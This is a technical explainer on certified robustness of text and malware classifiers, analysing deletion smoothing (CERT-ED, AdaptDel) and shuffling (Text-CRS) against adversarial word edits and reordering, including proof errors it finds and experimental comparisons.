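### More than two classes

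With three or more classes, the predicted class can win with fewer than half of the copies, and its lead depends on how many the runner-up gets. RS-Del uses only the winner's frequency, while CERT-ED (Huang et al.) also uses the runner-up's.

Write μ₁ for a lower bound on the winner's frequency and μ₂ for an upper bound on the runner-up's. After r substitutions, the winner still has at least μ₁ − 1 + p^r. The runner-up has at most μ₂ + 1 − p^r, because in the worst case it gains every copy that contains a new word. The winner stays ahead as long as

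2p^r > 2 − (μ₁ − μ₂),

so the radius is log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p, rounded down. All the other classes start at or below the runner-up's frequency, so the same limit applies to them. Substitutions are again the worst case when the attacker may make any kind of edit.

The radius is log(1/(1 + μ₁ − μ₂)) / log p for an attacker who can only insert words into the certified text, and log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)) / log p for one who can only delete them. All three formulas depend on the top two classes only through the gap μ₁ − μ₂. With two classes, μ₂ is 1 − μ₁, so the gap is 2μ₁ − 1 and the formulas reduce to the ones for RS-Del.

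Suppose there are four classes, and the winner gets 70% of the copies while the others get 10% each. At a deletion rate of 99%, RS-Del certifies 22 edits and CERT-ED certifies 35. If one other class got all of the remaining 30%, both would certify 22. If the winner got 45% and the runner-up 20%, RS-Del could certify nothing, while CERT-ED would certify 13 edits. The maximum radius is the same for both methods, because the gap between the top two classes' shares cannot exceed 1.

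The theorem in the RS-Del paper covers any number of classes, although the paper's experiments on malware have only two. The CERT-ED paper describes RS-Del as limited to binary classification, which is true only of those experiments. CERT-ED therefore improves an existing multiclass guarantee.

The extra information requires a second estimate from the same copies, and both bounds have to hold at once. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues therefore allow each bound half of the accepted risk, 2.5% instead of 5%. This has little effect on the radius, which is still 137 with 4,000 unanimous copies and a deletion rate of 99.5%.

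### Unequal decision thresholds

Attackers of a malware detector want malicious files to pass as benign, and few have a reason to make a benign file look malicious. Huang and colleagues therefore let the smoothed classifier favour a class. Each class has an adjustable number η, which the smoothed classifier subtracts from the class's frequency before choosing the class with the largest result.

With two classes whose values of η sum to 1, the smoothed classifier labels a file malicious if the share of copies classified as malicious is at least the malicious class's η. This η is the decision threshold ν for a malicious prediction, and the threshold for a benign prediction is 1 − ν. The radius reaches its ceiling when μ = 1, at log ν / log p for malicious predictions and log(1 − ν) / log p for benign ones. Lowering ν therefore raises the ceiling for malicious files and lowers it for benign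 ones. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the ceilings are as follows.

| Share of malicious copies needed to call a file malicious | Ceiling for malicious files | Ceiling for benign files |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 138 |
| 25% | 276 | 57 |
| 10% | 459 | 21 |
| 5% | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 918 | 2 |

A low threshold on its own would cause many false alarms. At 5%, the detector flags a benign file once the base classifier labels 5% of its copies malicious. Huang and colleagues therefore also adjust the base classifier so that the detector flags about 0.5% of benign files at every setting. This makes the base classifier less likely to label a copy malicious, which can also reduce μ for malicious files. At a threshold of 1%, their median radius was 582, compared with the ceiling of 918.

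The RS-Del table also has an error that appears at low thresholds. For an attacker who may insert and delete but not substitute, it gives log(ν/μ)/log p, which is the radius for inserting words into the certified text. The radius for deleting words is smaller unless ν is at least one half or μ is at least 1 − ν. With p = 0.995, ν = 0.05 and μ = 0.6, the table gives 495 edits, but the guarantee covers only 172 deletions. The reported experiments do not use this row.

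With three or more classes, the RS-Del formula for ν is valid but stricter than necessary. Suppose η is 0 for the predicted class and 0.1 for every other class, so that the rule slightly favours the prediction. The formula then requires a confidence of 0.9, up from 0.5 when η is the same for every class. A threshold of 0.45 is enough, because if the predicted class has at least 45% of the copies, any other class has at most 55%, or 45% after subtracting 0.1. The two-class formula, ν = (1 + η of the predicted class − the smallest η among the others)/2, gives this value and works for any number of classes.

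### The unit of an edit

The formulas apply to any sequence, whether of words, bytes or other units, as long as random deletion removes the same units used to count the attacker's edits. The choice of unit is therefore part of the assumption about the attacker.

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues use the term "adversary's tokenizer" for the procedure that splits the text into units, which is separate from the model's own tokenizer. Their experiments use whole words as the units. The base classifier, a pretrained language model called RoBERTa, splits the surviving words into smaller pieces, but these do not affect the radius.

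Splitting at individual characters would give a certificate against a limited number of typing errors, but the base classifier would have to work with scattered letters. At a deletion rate of 90%, a five-letter word survives intact in one copy out of ten if the mechanism deletes words, and in one out of 100,000 if it deletes characters.

Removing the space in "good film" is one character edit but two word edits, because it replaces one word with "goodfilm" and deletes the other. An attacker who splits and joins words therefore uses up a word-level radius faster than one who misspells them.

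For programs, Huang and colleagues compare counting edits in bytes with counting them in machine instructions, which they identify with the disassembler Ghidra. One of their examples contains three consecutive instructions of one, two and three bytes. Replacing all three takes three instruction edits or up to six byte edits. Deleting bytes can also leave fragments of instructions in a copy, which deleting whole instructions avoids.

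At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 whether edits were counted in bytes or in instructions. Because an instruction can span several bytes, the instruction certificate can cover more changed bytes, but it depends on how the disassembler divides the attacked file. Instructions vary in length on the processors in question, so inserting one byte can shift the boundaries of the instructions after it. A one-byte edit may then change several instructions, so a radius of 137 instructions does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same under every change of 137 bytes.

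## Deletion rates that change with the length of the text

One deletion rate rarely suits texts of very different lengths. The table shows how many words remain on average after deletion in a 20-word sentence and a 400-word article. The last column gives the upper bound on the certified radius.

| Deletion rate | Words left of 20 | Words left of 400 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 3 |
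| 95% | 1 | 20 | 13 |

At a deletion rate of 95%, about 36% of the copies of the short sentence are empty, and the base classifier can only guess on those. At 80%, the article keeps 80 words, probably far more than a classifier needs to recognise its topic, but the certificate covers at most three edits.

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two news items. "Money Funds Fell in Latest Week" has six words, and a sentence about the South African central bank has 23. Randomly deleting 60% of the first and 90% of the second leaves between two and three words of each on average. AdaptDel follows this idea by setting the deletion rate according to the text's length. A variant, AdaptDel+, finds suitable rates by experiment for each range of lengths.

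### Why the fixed-rate formula no longer applies

The fixed-rate proof works because the probabilities of two matched deletions always differ by the same factor. When the rate depends on the text's length, an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the rate, so the factor is no longer constant.

Write p for the deletion rate of the original text x and q for that of the altered text x′. If a matched pair of deletions leaves k words, the deletion of x′ is more or less likely than its partner by the factor

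q^|x′| / p^|x| × ρ^k, where ρ = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

If the deletion rates are equal, ρ is 1 and the factor does not depend on how many words survive. If the altered text has the higher rate, ρ is below 1 and the factor shrinks with each surviving word.

A deletion rate that leaves one word on average is 1/2 for "good film" and 2/3 for "not good film". The table lists the copies that the two texts have in common.

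| Remaining text | From "good film" | From "not good film" | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/4 | 8/27 | 1.19 |
| good | 1/4 | 4/27 | 0.59 |
| film | 1/4 | 4/27 | 0.59 |
| good film | 1/4 | 2/27 | 0.30 |

Suppose one base classifier returns "positive" for every copy except the empty one, and another returns it for every copy except "good film". Both have a confidence of 0.75 on the original. After the insertion, these copies guarantee the first classifier a confidence of 10/27, or about 0.37, and the second 16/27, or about 0.59. At a fixed rate of 1/2, they would guarantee both 0.375. When the rate changes with length, the confidence on the original therefore does not determine how much of it carries over to the altered text, so the proof has to find the classifier for which the least carries over.

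### The worst classifier as a knapsack problem

Huang and colleagues treat the search for this classifier as a bounded knapsack problem. Each matched deletion is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original text, and its value is the probability of its partner under the altered text. The worst classifier returns the predicted class on a set of items whose total weight is at least its confidence on the original text and whose total value is as small as possible.

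The number of items is very large, but the ratio of value to weight depends only on how many words remain. If the common subsequence w has N words, all C(N, k) deletions that leave k of them form one group of identical items. A greedy method solves the problem almost exactly by taking whole groups in increasing order of ratio until the total weight is sufficient.

If the altered text has the higher rate, the longest copies have the lowest ratios, so the worst classifier is right on long copies and wrong on short ones. If the altered text has the lower rate, the reverse is true. In the example, the greedy method takes "good film" first and then the two one-word copies. The weights of these three copies add up to exactly 0.75, so the worst classifier fails only on the empty text.

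This resembles the Neyman-Pearson construction, but the knapsack sorts deletions instead of the resulting texts. Doing so avoids counting how many deletions lead to the same text, but it leaves the same slack as before when words repeat.

Usually only part of the last group is needed, and matching the weight exactly may require a fraction of an item. The proof rounds the number of items down, so the selection weighs slightly too little and its value can only be lower than that of the true worst case. The bound stays valid, and for a text of ordinary length the loss is negligible because a single deletion has a tiny probability.

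Extending the two-step argument for fixed rates gives the complete bound for a pair of texts. As before, a is the number of unmatched words in x and b is the number in x′.

1. Delete the unmatched words of x. The confidence on w, still at rate p, is at least t = (μ − 1 + p^a)/p^a.
2. Change the rate from p to q while leaving w as it is. The knapsack gives the lowest confidence that can result, G(t).
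3. Add the unmatched words of x′. Random deletion removes all of them with probability q^b.

The confidence on the altered text is therefore at least q^b × G(t). When the rates are equal, G(t) is t, and the formula becomes the earlier pair bound.

The published formula is slightly weaker than the full calculation. It fills the knapsack only up to μ − 1 + p^a and then multiplies the result by q^b/p^a. This scales up the items with the lowest ratios, whereas the full calculation must add items with higher ratios. The two give the same result when the rates are equal or the attacker has only inserted words.

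The next table shows how much the changing rate matters for a 400-word text with μ = 0.95, if the rule keeps 20 words on average whatever the length. The deletion rate is 95% for the original text, 95.13% after eleven insertions and 94.86% after eleven deletions.

| Eleven edits by the attacker | Lowest confidence, rate fixed at 95% | Lowest confidence, rate changes with length |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 0.519 | 0.519 |
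| Insertions | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| Deletions | 0.912 | 0.889 |

Substitutions don't change the length of the text, so the deletion rate stays the same and the old formula still holds. Insertions raise the rate, so the new words are deleted slightly more often, which makes up for the shift in the lengths of the copies. Only deletions give a noticeably worse result, 0.823 by the published formula, but this doesn't affect the radius because substitutions limit it.

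### Searching over the numbers of edits

With a fixed deletion rate, substitutions are always the worst case and one formula gives the radius, but if the rate varies, the certification algorithm has to check which edits are worst. When the rate depends only on the length of the text, the bound depends only on μ, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their common subsequence. The numbers of words the attacker inserts, deletes and substitutes determine these lengths, so the algorithm only has to check every combination of those three numbers.

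The algorithm starts at radius zero and increases it by one edit at a time. For r edits there are (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 combinations, or 91 for twelve edits. For each, the algorithm computes a lower bound for the winning class and an upper bound for the runner-up, which comes from a second knapsack that maximises the value. It stops at the first radius where some combination lets the runner-up catch up, and the certified radius is the one before. (The printed pseudocode returns the failing radius, which is one edit too many, while the text of the paper describes the correct rule.)

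The total work grows with about the fourth power of the radius, but it is simple arithmetic. Huang and colleagues report that it takes less than 5% of the running time, most of which goes into classifying the copies.

A rate that depended on the words would be much harder to certify, because each neighbouring text could have a different rate. The paper includes an algorithm for this case, which estimates μ once, for the original text, and then applies the pair bound to every neighbour. But even a short news item has millions of neighbours at edit distance 1, so the method is impractical except at very small radii.

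### How AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ set the rate

In the experiments, AdaptDel uses the rate

max(p_min, 1 − m/|x|),

where p_min is a minimum rate and m is the number of words that should survive on average. Huang and colleagues choose m so that a text of average length gets exactly the minimum rate. With p_min = 90% on a collection of emails averaging 228 words, m is 23.

| Words in the text | Deletion rate | Words left on average | Most substitutions certifiable |
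|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| 230 | 90% | 23 | 6 |
| 400 | 94.3% | 23 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 23 | 29 |
| 2,000 | 98.9% | 23 | 59 |

For texts longer than average, the ceiling grows in proportion to the text, at about 3% of its words. For shorter texts, AdaptDel uses a fixed rate of 90%, so the 20-word text still keeps only two words. The rule therefore addresses only the long-text half of the problem that motivated it. Huang and colleagues say that short texts would get a radius of zero without the minimum rate, and they accept some loss of accuracy to avoid this.

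AdaptDel+ has no such minimum. It divides the training texts into bins by length and looks for the best average number of surviving words in each bin. There are 17 bins for Yelp reviews, 16 for film reviews, six for news and four for emails. The calibration proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a sample of training texts from the bin, 50 for the emails and 200 for the other collections.
2. Try a number of surviving words and find the largest radius at which certified accuracy on the sample is still at least 75%, or 40% for Yelp.
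3. Narrow the range of candidates by golden-section search, a method for finding the peak of a curve that rises and then falls, and repeat. Ties in the radius go to the candidate with the higher certified accuracy.

The search covers deletion rates of roughly 70% to 99%. To reduce computation, the calibration uses only 32 copies to predict a class and 256 to certify it, but it still took between 8 and 12 hours per collection on an A100 graphics processor. Huang and colleagues train the base classifier before the rates are known, so they use texts with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%. They do not retrain it afterwards.

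The guarantee holds for any rule that fixes the rate from the length in advance, including a calibrated one. But a rule with steps has a weakness at the bin boundaries that the smooth rule lacks. One of the email bins ends at 229 words and the next begins at 230. Suppose calibration gave an average of 10 surviving words in the first bin and 20 in the second. Inserting one word into a 229-word email would then double the average length of its copies, and the bound would fall from 0.95 to about 0.13. At a confidence of 0.95, the email would therefore get a radius of zero.

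How much is lost because of this depends on the size of the actual steps, which can go up or down. Huang and colleagues observe that noise in the samples sometimes leaves fewer surviving words in a bin for longer texts than in one for shorter texts, and they suggest smoothing the values.

### Accuracy and certified edits on four collections

The experiments cover four tasks: predicting star ratings from one to five for Yelp reviews (134 words on average), classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative (231 words), detecting spam in the SpamAssassin emails (228 words), and detecting unreliable news in the LUN collection (270 words). All the methods use RoBERTa as the base classifier. The baselines are CERT-ED, with a fixed deletion rate of 90%, and RanMASK, which masks 90% of the words and certifies only against substitutions.

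In the table, a wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero. The last column gives the exponent, in powers of ten, of the median certified cardinality, which is the number of texts a certificate covers. For Yelp, that median is zero, so the column gives a quartile instead, evidently the upper one.

| Collection | Method | Accuracy | Mean radius | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | RanMASK | 57.2% | 0.61 | 0 |
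| | CERT-ED | 58.6% | 0.75 | 7.2 |
| | AdaptDel | 57.0% | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| | AdaptDel+ | 56.2% | 0.77 | 6.8 |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 86.9% | 2.33 | 14.0 |
| | CERT-ED | 88.3% | 2.35 | 14.5 |
| | AdaptDel | 88.0% | 2.86 | 14.8 |
| | AdaptDel+ | 88.1% | 2.77 | 14.0 |
| SpamAssassin | RanMASK | 97.7% | 5.09 | 37.5 |
| | CERT-ED | 97.8% | 5.03 | 38.7 |
| | AdaptDel | 97.7% | 6.25 | 38.8 |
| | AdaptDel+ | 96.9% | 12.35 | 72.7 |
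| LUN | RanMASK | 97.9% | 4.83 | 34.5 |
| | CERT-ED | 98.2% | 4.94 | 37.7 |
| | AdaptDel | 97.9% | 5.65 | 38.9 |
| | AdaptDel+ | 95.1% | 10.69 | 66.9 |

(One version of the paper labels the IMDB rows SpamAssassin and the SpamAssassin rows Yelp. A second table, which repeats the AdaptDel figures, shows which is which.)

Without smoothing, RoBERTa's accuracy is 69.3% on Yelp, 93.5% on IMDB, 98.0% on SpamAssassin and 99.2% on LUN. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from deleting words, and varying the deletion rate adds little. The largest further loss is 3.1 points, for AdaptDel+ on LUN, where calibration was allowed to lower accuracy to as little as 75% to get a larger radius.

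The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in median cardinality. The largest gain in the table is on SpamAssassin, where the exponent rises from 38.7 to 72.7, a difference of 34. With texts of this length and a vocabulary of some 50,000 words, each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million. The gain corresponds to only five or six more edits, from about six to about twelve, in emails that average 228 words.

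Also, only AdaptDel+ achieves this gain. AdaptDel raises the exponent on SpamAssassin by only 0.13, probably because more than half of the emails are shorter than the mean and so get the same 90% deletion rate as in CERT-ED. Similarly, Huang and colleagues report an average improvement in mean radius of over 50%, but the average improvement over CERT-ED is about 71% for AdaptDel+ and 23% for AdaptDel.

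It is hard to tell from the table how much of this comes from adapting the rate and how much from deleting more words. AdaptDel's deletion rate is never below CERT-ED's 90%, and it is higher for long texts. Raising the fixed rate to 95% would also have raised the ceiling from six edits to 13. The fairest test would compare AdaptDel+ with the fixed rate that gives the same accuracy, but the main comparison includes only the 90% fixed rate.

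Results for AdaptDel with different minimum rates suggest that heavier deletion explains much of the gain. The table shows accuracy and mean radius.

| Minimum rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9%; 0.16 | 94.6%; 0.34 | 98.2%; 0.53 | 99.3%; 0.53 |
| 80% | 63.1%; 0.61 | 90.6%; 1.61 | 98.0%; 3.20 | 98.7%; 2.96 |
| 90% | 57.0%; 0.99 | 88.0%; 2.86 | 97.7%; 6.25 | 97.9%; 5.65 |
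| 95% | 48.4%; 1.41 | 85.3%; 4.26 | 97.7%; 11.58 | 96.2%; 9.64 |

With a minimum deletion rate of 95%, plain AdaptDel nearly matches the radius of AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN. It is also more accurate on both and needs no calibration. The task matters even more. Raising the minimum from 50% to 95% lowers accuracy by half a point on spam and almost 20 points on Yelp. A few scattered words seem to be enough to recognise spam, while telling a three-star review from a four-star one requires much more of the text.

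Splitting each test set into quarters by length gives the clearest evidence for adapting the deletion rate. On Yelp and IMDB, the methods differ little in the shorter quarters, and the variable rates gain most in the longest quarter, which has most of the variation in length. On SpamAssassin, AdaptDel+ does better at all lengths. On LUN, it does worse than the others in the shortest quarter, which Huang and colleagues attribute to unstable calibration.

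### Cost and resistance to actual attacks

Higher deletion rates also make long texts faster to classify. The table gives the average time in seconds to predict and certify one text, using 5,000 copies in total.

| Method | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 9.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 14.6 |
| CERT-ED | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| AdaptDel | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| AdaptDel+ | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

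RanMASK is slowest because masked texts keep their full length. Huang and colleagues state that AdaptDel is 20% faster than CERT-ED, based on a separate benchmark on SpamAssassin. In the table, however, AdaptDel is 23% slower than CERT-ED on SpamAssassin and faster on the other three collections.

AdaptDel's larger certificates did not make it more resistant to known attacks than CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues ran five attacks on 200 texts from each of three collections, and the two methods performed about equally well. On IMDB, TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones, cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 86% to 48.5% and CERT-ED's from 88% to 53%. FreeLB, a defence that trains on adversarial examples and offers no guarantee, fell much further, from 94% to 10%. TextFooler still changed many of the two smoothed classifiers' predictions, in cases where it made more edits than the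 certified radius allows or the text had no certified radius.

Two papers from 2026 build on deletion smoothing with a fixed rate. One of them, *Certified Circuits*, deletes examples from a dataset instead of words from a text. It aims to identify the parts of a neural network responsible for some behaviour, so that a limited number of edits to the dataset cannot change which parts are identified.

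In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) try to avoid the thousands of random copies that certification requires. Their method approves a prediction if the base classifier's score on a single random copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of unlabelled texts, using a full certificate to find predictions that might not be stable. The guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average share of future texts whose prediction an attack has changed but the method still approves.

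On short news items, with CERT-ED as the full certificate and a tolerance of 5%, the test that needs less computation approved 70.7% of the texts for one insertion and 23.9% for three, compared with 89.3% and 61.8% for CERT-ED. In the forms of their method that need the least computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues use the same bound for every text. AdaptDel's bound also depends on the text's length, so combining the two methods would probably require taking the worst case over all lengths.

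## Random shuffling as a guarantee against reordering

An attacker who only reorders a text neither adds nor removes words. Text-CRS therefore stores the words separately from their positions, so reordering changes only the positions.

### Separating the words from their positions

Zhang and colleagues first cut or pad every text to the same length n. In their experiments, each token's embedding is a vector of 300 numbers for the LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) and 768 for BERT. Stacked in order, these vectors form the embedding matrix w, with one row per token.

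A second matrix, the n×n matrix u, records the word order. Each row contains a single 1, whose column shows which word goes in that position. The classifier receives the product u·w, which equals w for an unaltered text because the 1s lie on the diagonal. Swapping the first and third rows of u changes the product from "dog bites man" to "man bites dog" without changing w.

Without this separation, moving a single word to the front would count as a large change, because it replaces many rows of the product with different vectors. In u, a reordering is a list of whole numbers giving how many places each word has moved. For "man bites dog" the list is +2, 0 and −2, so the position shift is 4. Synonym substitution changes only w, while insertion and deletion change both matrices.

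To smooth against reordering, Zhang and colleagues divide the n positions into groups of equal length and shuffle the words at random within each group. Let p_A be a lower bound on the share of copies that receive the most frequent class, and p_B an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. The theorem states that the prediction stays the same for every reordering with a position shift of up to

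λ(p_A − p_B),

where λ measures how much the mechanism shuffles. With shares of 95% and 5%, the radius is 0.9λ.

The paper defines λ in two ways. The description of the method divides the text into n/λ groups of length λ, but the experiments use groups of length 2λ, with 2λ set to n/4, n/2 and n. Zhang, Hong and colleagues also list 64, 128 and 256 as values of 2λ in *TextCRS*, the paper's code repository, which implies that n is 256. If the mechanism shuffles all 256 positions and the shares are again 95% and 5%, the radius is 230 by the first definition and 115 by the second.

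### The noise in the proof and the noise in the shuffle

The proof treats each word's position as a number and adds random noise to it, drawn uniformly between −λ and λ and independently for each word. If an attacker moves a word by s places, the range of its possible noisy positions also moves by s. The old and new ranges are both 2λ wide, so a fraction s/(2λ) of each lies outside the other.

Moving a word by s positions can change the probability of any class by at most s/(2λ), so a reordering with a total position shift of S can change it by at most S/(2λ). In the worst case, the top class loses this much probability and the runner-up gains it. The top class therefore stays ahead as long as S is less than λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the original probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. This argument is correct for this kind of noise.

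A shuffle is a different kind of noise. It moves words by whole numbers of places, which would do little harm on its own, and the new positions depend on one another because no two words can take the same place. The main problem is that the range of places a word can land in does not move with the word. When words are shuffled within fixed groups of ten, a word can land in any of its group's ten places, wherever it started. Moving a word within its group before the shuffle therefore leaves its range unchanged, but moving it one place into the next group changes the entire range.

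Suppose the groups are fixed blocks of two consecutive words, and an attacker swaps the second and third words of "dogs bite men often". The table lists every possible shuffled copy of the original and altered sentences, all equally likely.

| Copies of "dogs bite men often" | Copies of "dogs men bite often" |
|---|---|
| dogs bite men often | dogs men bite often |
| bite dogs men often | men dogs bite often |
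| dogs bite often men | dogs men often bite |
| bite dogs often men | men dogs often bite |

The two versions have no shuffled copy in common, because "bite" is always in the first half of the original's copies and always in the second half of the reordered version's copies. A base classifier could therefore return one class for every copy of the original and another for every copy of the reordered version. The same can happen with blocks of any length if all the words are different and the attacker swaps two neighbours across a block boundary. This swap has a position shift of only 2, but with blocks of 64 and a unanimous base classifier, the formula gives a radius of 64, or 32 by the other definition, so the theorem is false for fixed blocks.

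The paper's description of the groups as formed "uniformly and randomly" suggests another procedure. If this means that any positions can share a group, however far apart, and that each copy uses new groups, a word can land anywhere in the text. Swapping two neighbours then has the same effect on the distribution of copies as swapping the first and last words, so position shift is no longer the right measure.

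The theorem also fails in this case. If a text of 200 different words is shuffled within random groups of ten, the word from place 3 might go to place 87 in one copy, the word from place 87 to place 140, and so on until a word goes to place 3. All the places in such a chain belong to one group, so a chain has at most ten places.

If the attacker swaps two words before the shuffle and they fall into different groups, their two chains join into one. The joined chain has more than ten places in 55% of such cases. Two given words fall into different groups 95% of the time, so 52.5% of the copies have an order that shuffling the original text could never produce. According to the proof, swapping two neighbours should affect at most 10% of the copies, or 20% under the other definition of λ.

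The repository's README gives the group lengths but not how the groups are formed, so anyone who wants to rely on a certificate for a partial shuffle would have to check the sampling code.

The theorem would be true if the method were changed slightly, so that the groups are blocks of consecutive words and each copy places the boundaries between them at random. A boundary falls between any two neighbouring words with probability 1/L, where L is the group length. A reordering that moves no word across a boundary then does not change the distribution of the copies.

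When a reordering moves a word right across the gap between two positions, it must also move another word left across that gap. A position shift of S therefore involves at most S/2 gaps, and the probability that at least one of them is a boundary is at most S/(2L). The proof needs this bound, with λ equal to the full group length.

Another option is to add the proof's noise to each word's position and sort the words by the resulting numbers. The proof then applies directly, with noise between −λ and λ. Neither variant appears in the paper.

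### Shuffling the whole text

If one group covers the entire text, there are no boundaries to cross, and the reordering guarantee no longer depends on the theorem. The table compares a full shuffle with a shuffle in groups of two whose boundary is placed at random. (With three words, one of the groups has only one word.)

| Copy | Full shuffle of either text | Groups of two, from "dog bites man" | Groups of two, from "man bites dog" |
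|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| dog man bites | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| bites dog man | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| man bites dog | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| man dog bites | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| bites man dog | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |

After a full shuffle, the copies of a text have exactly the same distribution as the copies of any reordering of it. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the same class for all of them, however small that class's lead. The operator needs random samples only to find out which class is ahead.

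The formula greatly understates this guarantee. Reversing a text of 256 tokens gives a position shift of 32,768, while the formula covers a shift of at most 256, or 128 by the other definition. Zhang and colleagues do use the exact invariance in their methods against insertion and deletion, which always shuffle the whole text.

The drawback is that the classifier can't use word order at all. If the task is to identify who was bitten, the classifier must give the same answer for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so one of the answers is wrong even with a perfect base classifier. The same problem can arise with sentiment, since "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" consist of the same words.

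A model can also be made unaffected by word order without random copies, either by sorting the words alphabetically before processing them or by only counting them. Both methods need only one run, so if an attacker can only reorder words, using thousands of shuffled copies takes far more computation to get the same property.

It is also unclear whether a prediction should always stay the same when a text is reordered. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT, in a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, to check whether texts reordered by successful attacks still had a similar meaning to the originals. The answer was yes for 63% of news items, 53% of Amazon reviews and 60% of film reviews. These answers come from only one older model, and a review can lose some of its meaning and still be recognisably negative. But some of the reorderings that a certificate covers probably do change the text's meaning.

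### Moving words under random deletion

Random deletion also protects against reordering, and one can derive how much from the pair bound. If an attacker moves one word, the other n − 1 words stay in the same order, wherever the moved word lands. At most one word of the original is therefore unmatched. Since the length of the text does not change either, the confidence is at least

μ − 1 + p.

This is the same bound as for one substitution. The certificate for edit distance 2 also covers the move, but it would give only μ − 1 + p².

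When the attacker moves several words, the number of unmatched words is n minus the length of the longest common subsequence. This is also the smallest number of words that must be moved to turn one order into the other, known as the Ulam distance for sequences without repetitions. At Ulam distance k, the confidence is at least μ − 1 + p^k, so the radius for substitutions also applies to the number of words moved.

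The certificate also covers attacks that combine moves with other edits. A radius of five, for example, covers two substitutions, one insertion and two moves. This follows from Huang and colleagues' theorem for pairs of texts, although their table of radii lists only insertions, deletions and substitutions.

The pair bound is pessimistic when words move only a short distance, as when "good film" becomes "film good". Swapping two neighbours matters only in copies where both words survive. At a deletion rate of 90%, both survive in 1% of copies, so the confidence can fall by at most 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the pair bound. More generally, if a reordering reverses the relative order of R pairs of words, the remaining texts can differ only if both words of at least one such pair survive. At a deletion rate of p, the confidence can therefore fall by at most R(1 − p)².

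The table applies both bounds to a text of 200 different words, with a deletion rate of 95% and a confidence of 0.95.

| Reordering | Position shift | Words to move | Reversed pairs | Lowest confidence, from words moved | Lowest confidence, from reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbours | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Move the first word to the end | 398 | 1 | 199 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
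| Swap the words in every pair | 200 | 100 | 100 | no guarantee | 0.70 |
| Move the last 12 words to the front | 4,512 | 12 | 2,256 | 0.49 | no guarantee |
| Reverse the whole text | 20,000 | 199 | 19,900 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Counting moves works better when a few words move far, and counting reversed pairs when many words move slightly. Either bound gives a certificate if it is at least one half, so in this example deletion smoothing certifies the first three reorderings and just fails to certify the fourth.

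A guarantee on the number of reversed pairs also holds for position shift, because the number of pairs a reordering reverses is never greater than its position shift. At a deletion rate of 90% and a confidence of 0.95, random deletion therefore covers every reordering with a position shift of up to 45. With two classes, the Text-CRS formula gives the same radius for λ = 50 at the same confidence. But the two methods would rarely have the same confidence, since random deletion removes most of the words, while Text-CRS shuffles them.

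Deletion also loses much of the word order. The surviving words keep their sequence, but at a deletion rate of 90%, two neighbours such as "not good" survive together in only 1% of copies. Only 2.8% of the copies of "dog bites man" contain two or more words and so keep any word order. With a text this short, the smoothed classifier can hardly distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" unless its vote is nearly tied.

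### Results on news and reviews

Zhang and colleagues test their reordering method on AG's News, which contains news items in four topic classes, and on positive and negative reviews from Amazon and IMDB. The texts average 43, 81 and 215 words respectively. The table shows the accuracy of conventionally trained models without attack, followed by the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifiers for three group lengths.

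| Collection and model | Conventional model | n/4 | n/2 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, LSTM | 91.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| AG's News, BERT | 93.7% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.8% | 87.2% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| Amazon, BERT | 94.4% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.2% | 88.8% | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.5% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |

The last column is the most informative because a full shuffle extends the guarantee to every possible order of the words. Its average is 90.7%, only half a point below the conventional models' 91.2%. Each certified figure comes from a sample of 500 texts and could easily be off by two points, which probably explains why some certified accuracies are higher than the conventional model's accuracy.

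Measurements on the full test sets support the same conclusion. Training on fully shuffled texts lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs by at most 1.5 points, with the largest drop for the LSTM on Amazon reviews. BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose by half a point.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the amount of shuffling has little effect, particularly for BERT. But the three group lengths may differ less than they seem. If the groups are consecutive blocks in a text padded to 256 tokens, even the shortest block has 64 places, enough for an entire news item of average length, though longer IMDB reviews would keep some of their large-scale order. If the groups are random, a word stays in place in only one copy out of 64 at the shortest length and otherwise lands anywhere in the text, so even the longer reviews would lose nearly all of their large-scale order.

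The attack results show that the conventional models rely on word order. For each collection and model, Zhang and colleagues used the WordReorder attack to create 1,000 texts that the conventional model misclassified, and tested the smoothed classifiers on 500 of them. They compared Text-CRS with SAFER, which smooths by replacing words with random synonyms and has no guarantee against reordering. The first column of figures covers all the texts they attacked, and the other two cover only successful attacks.

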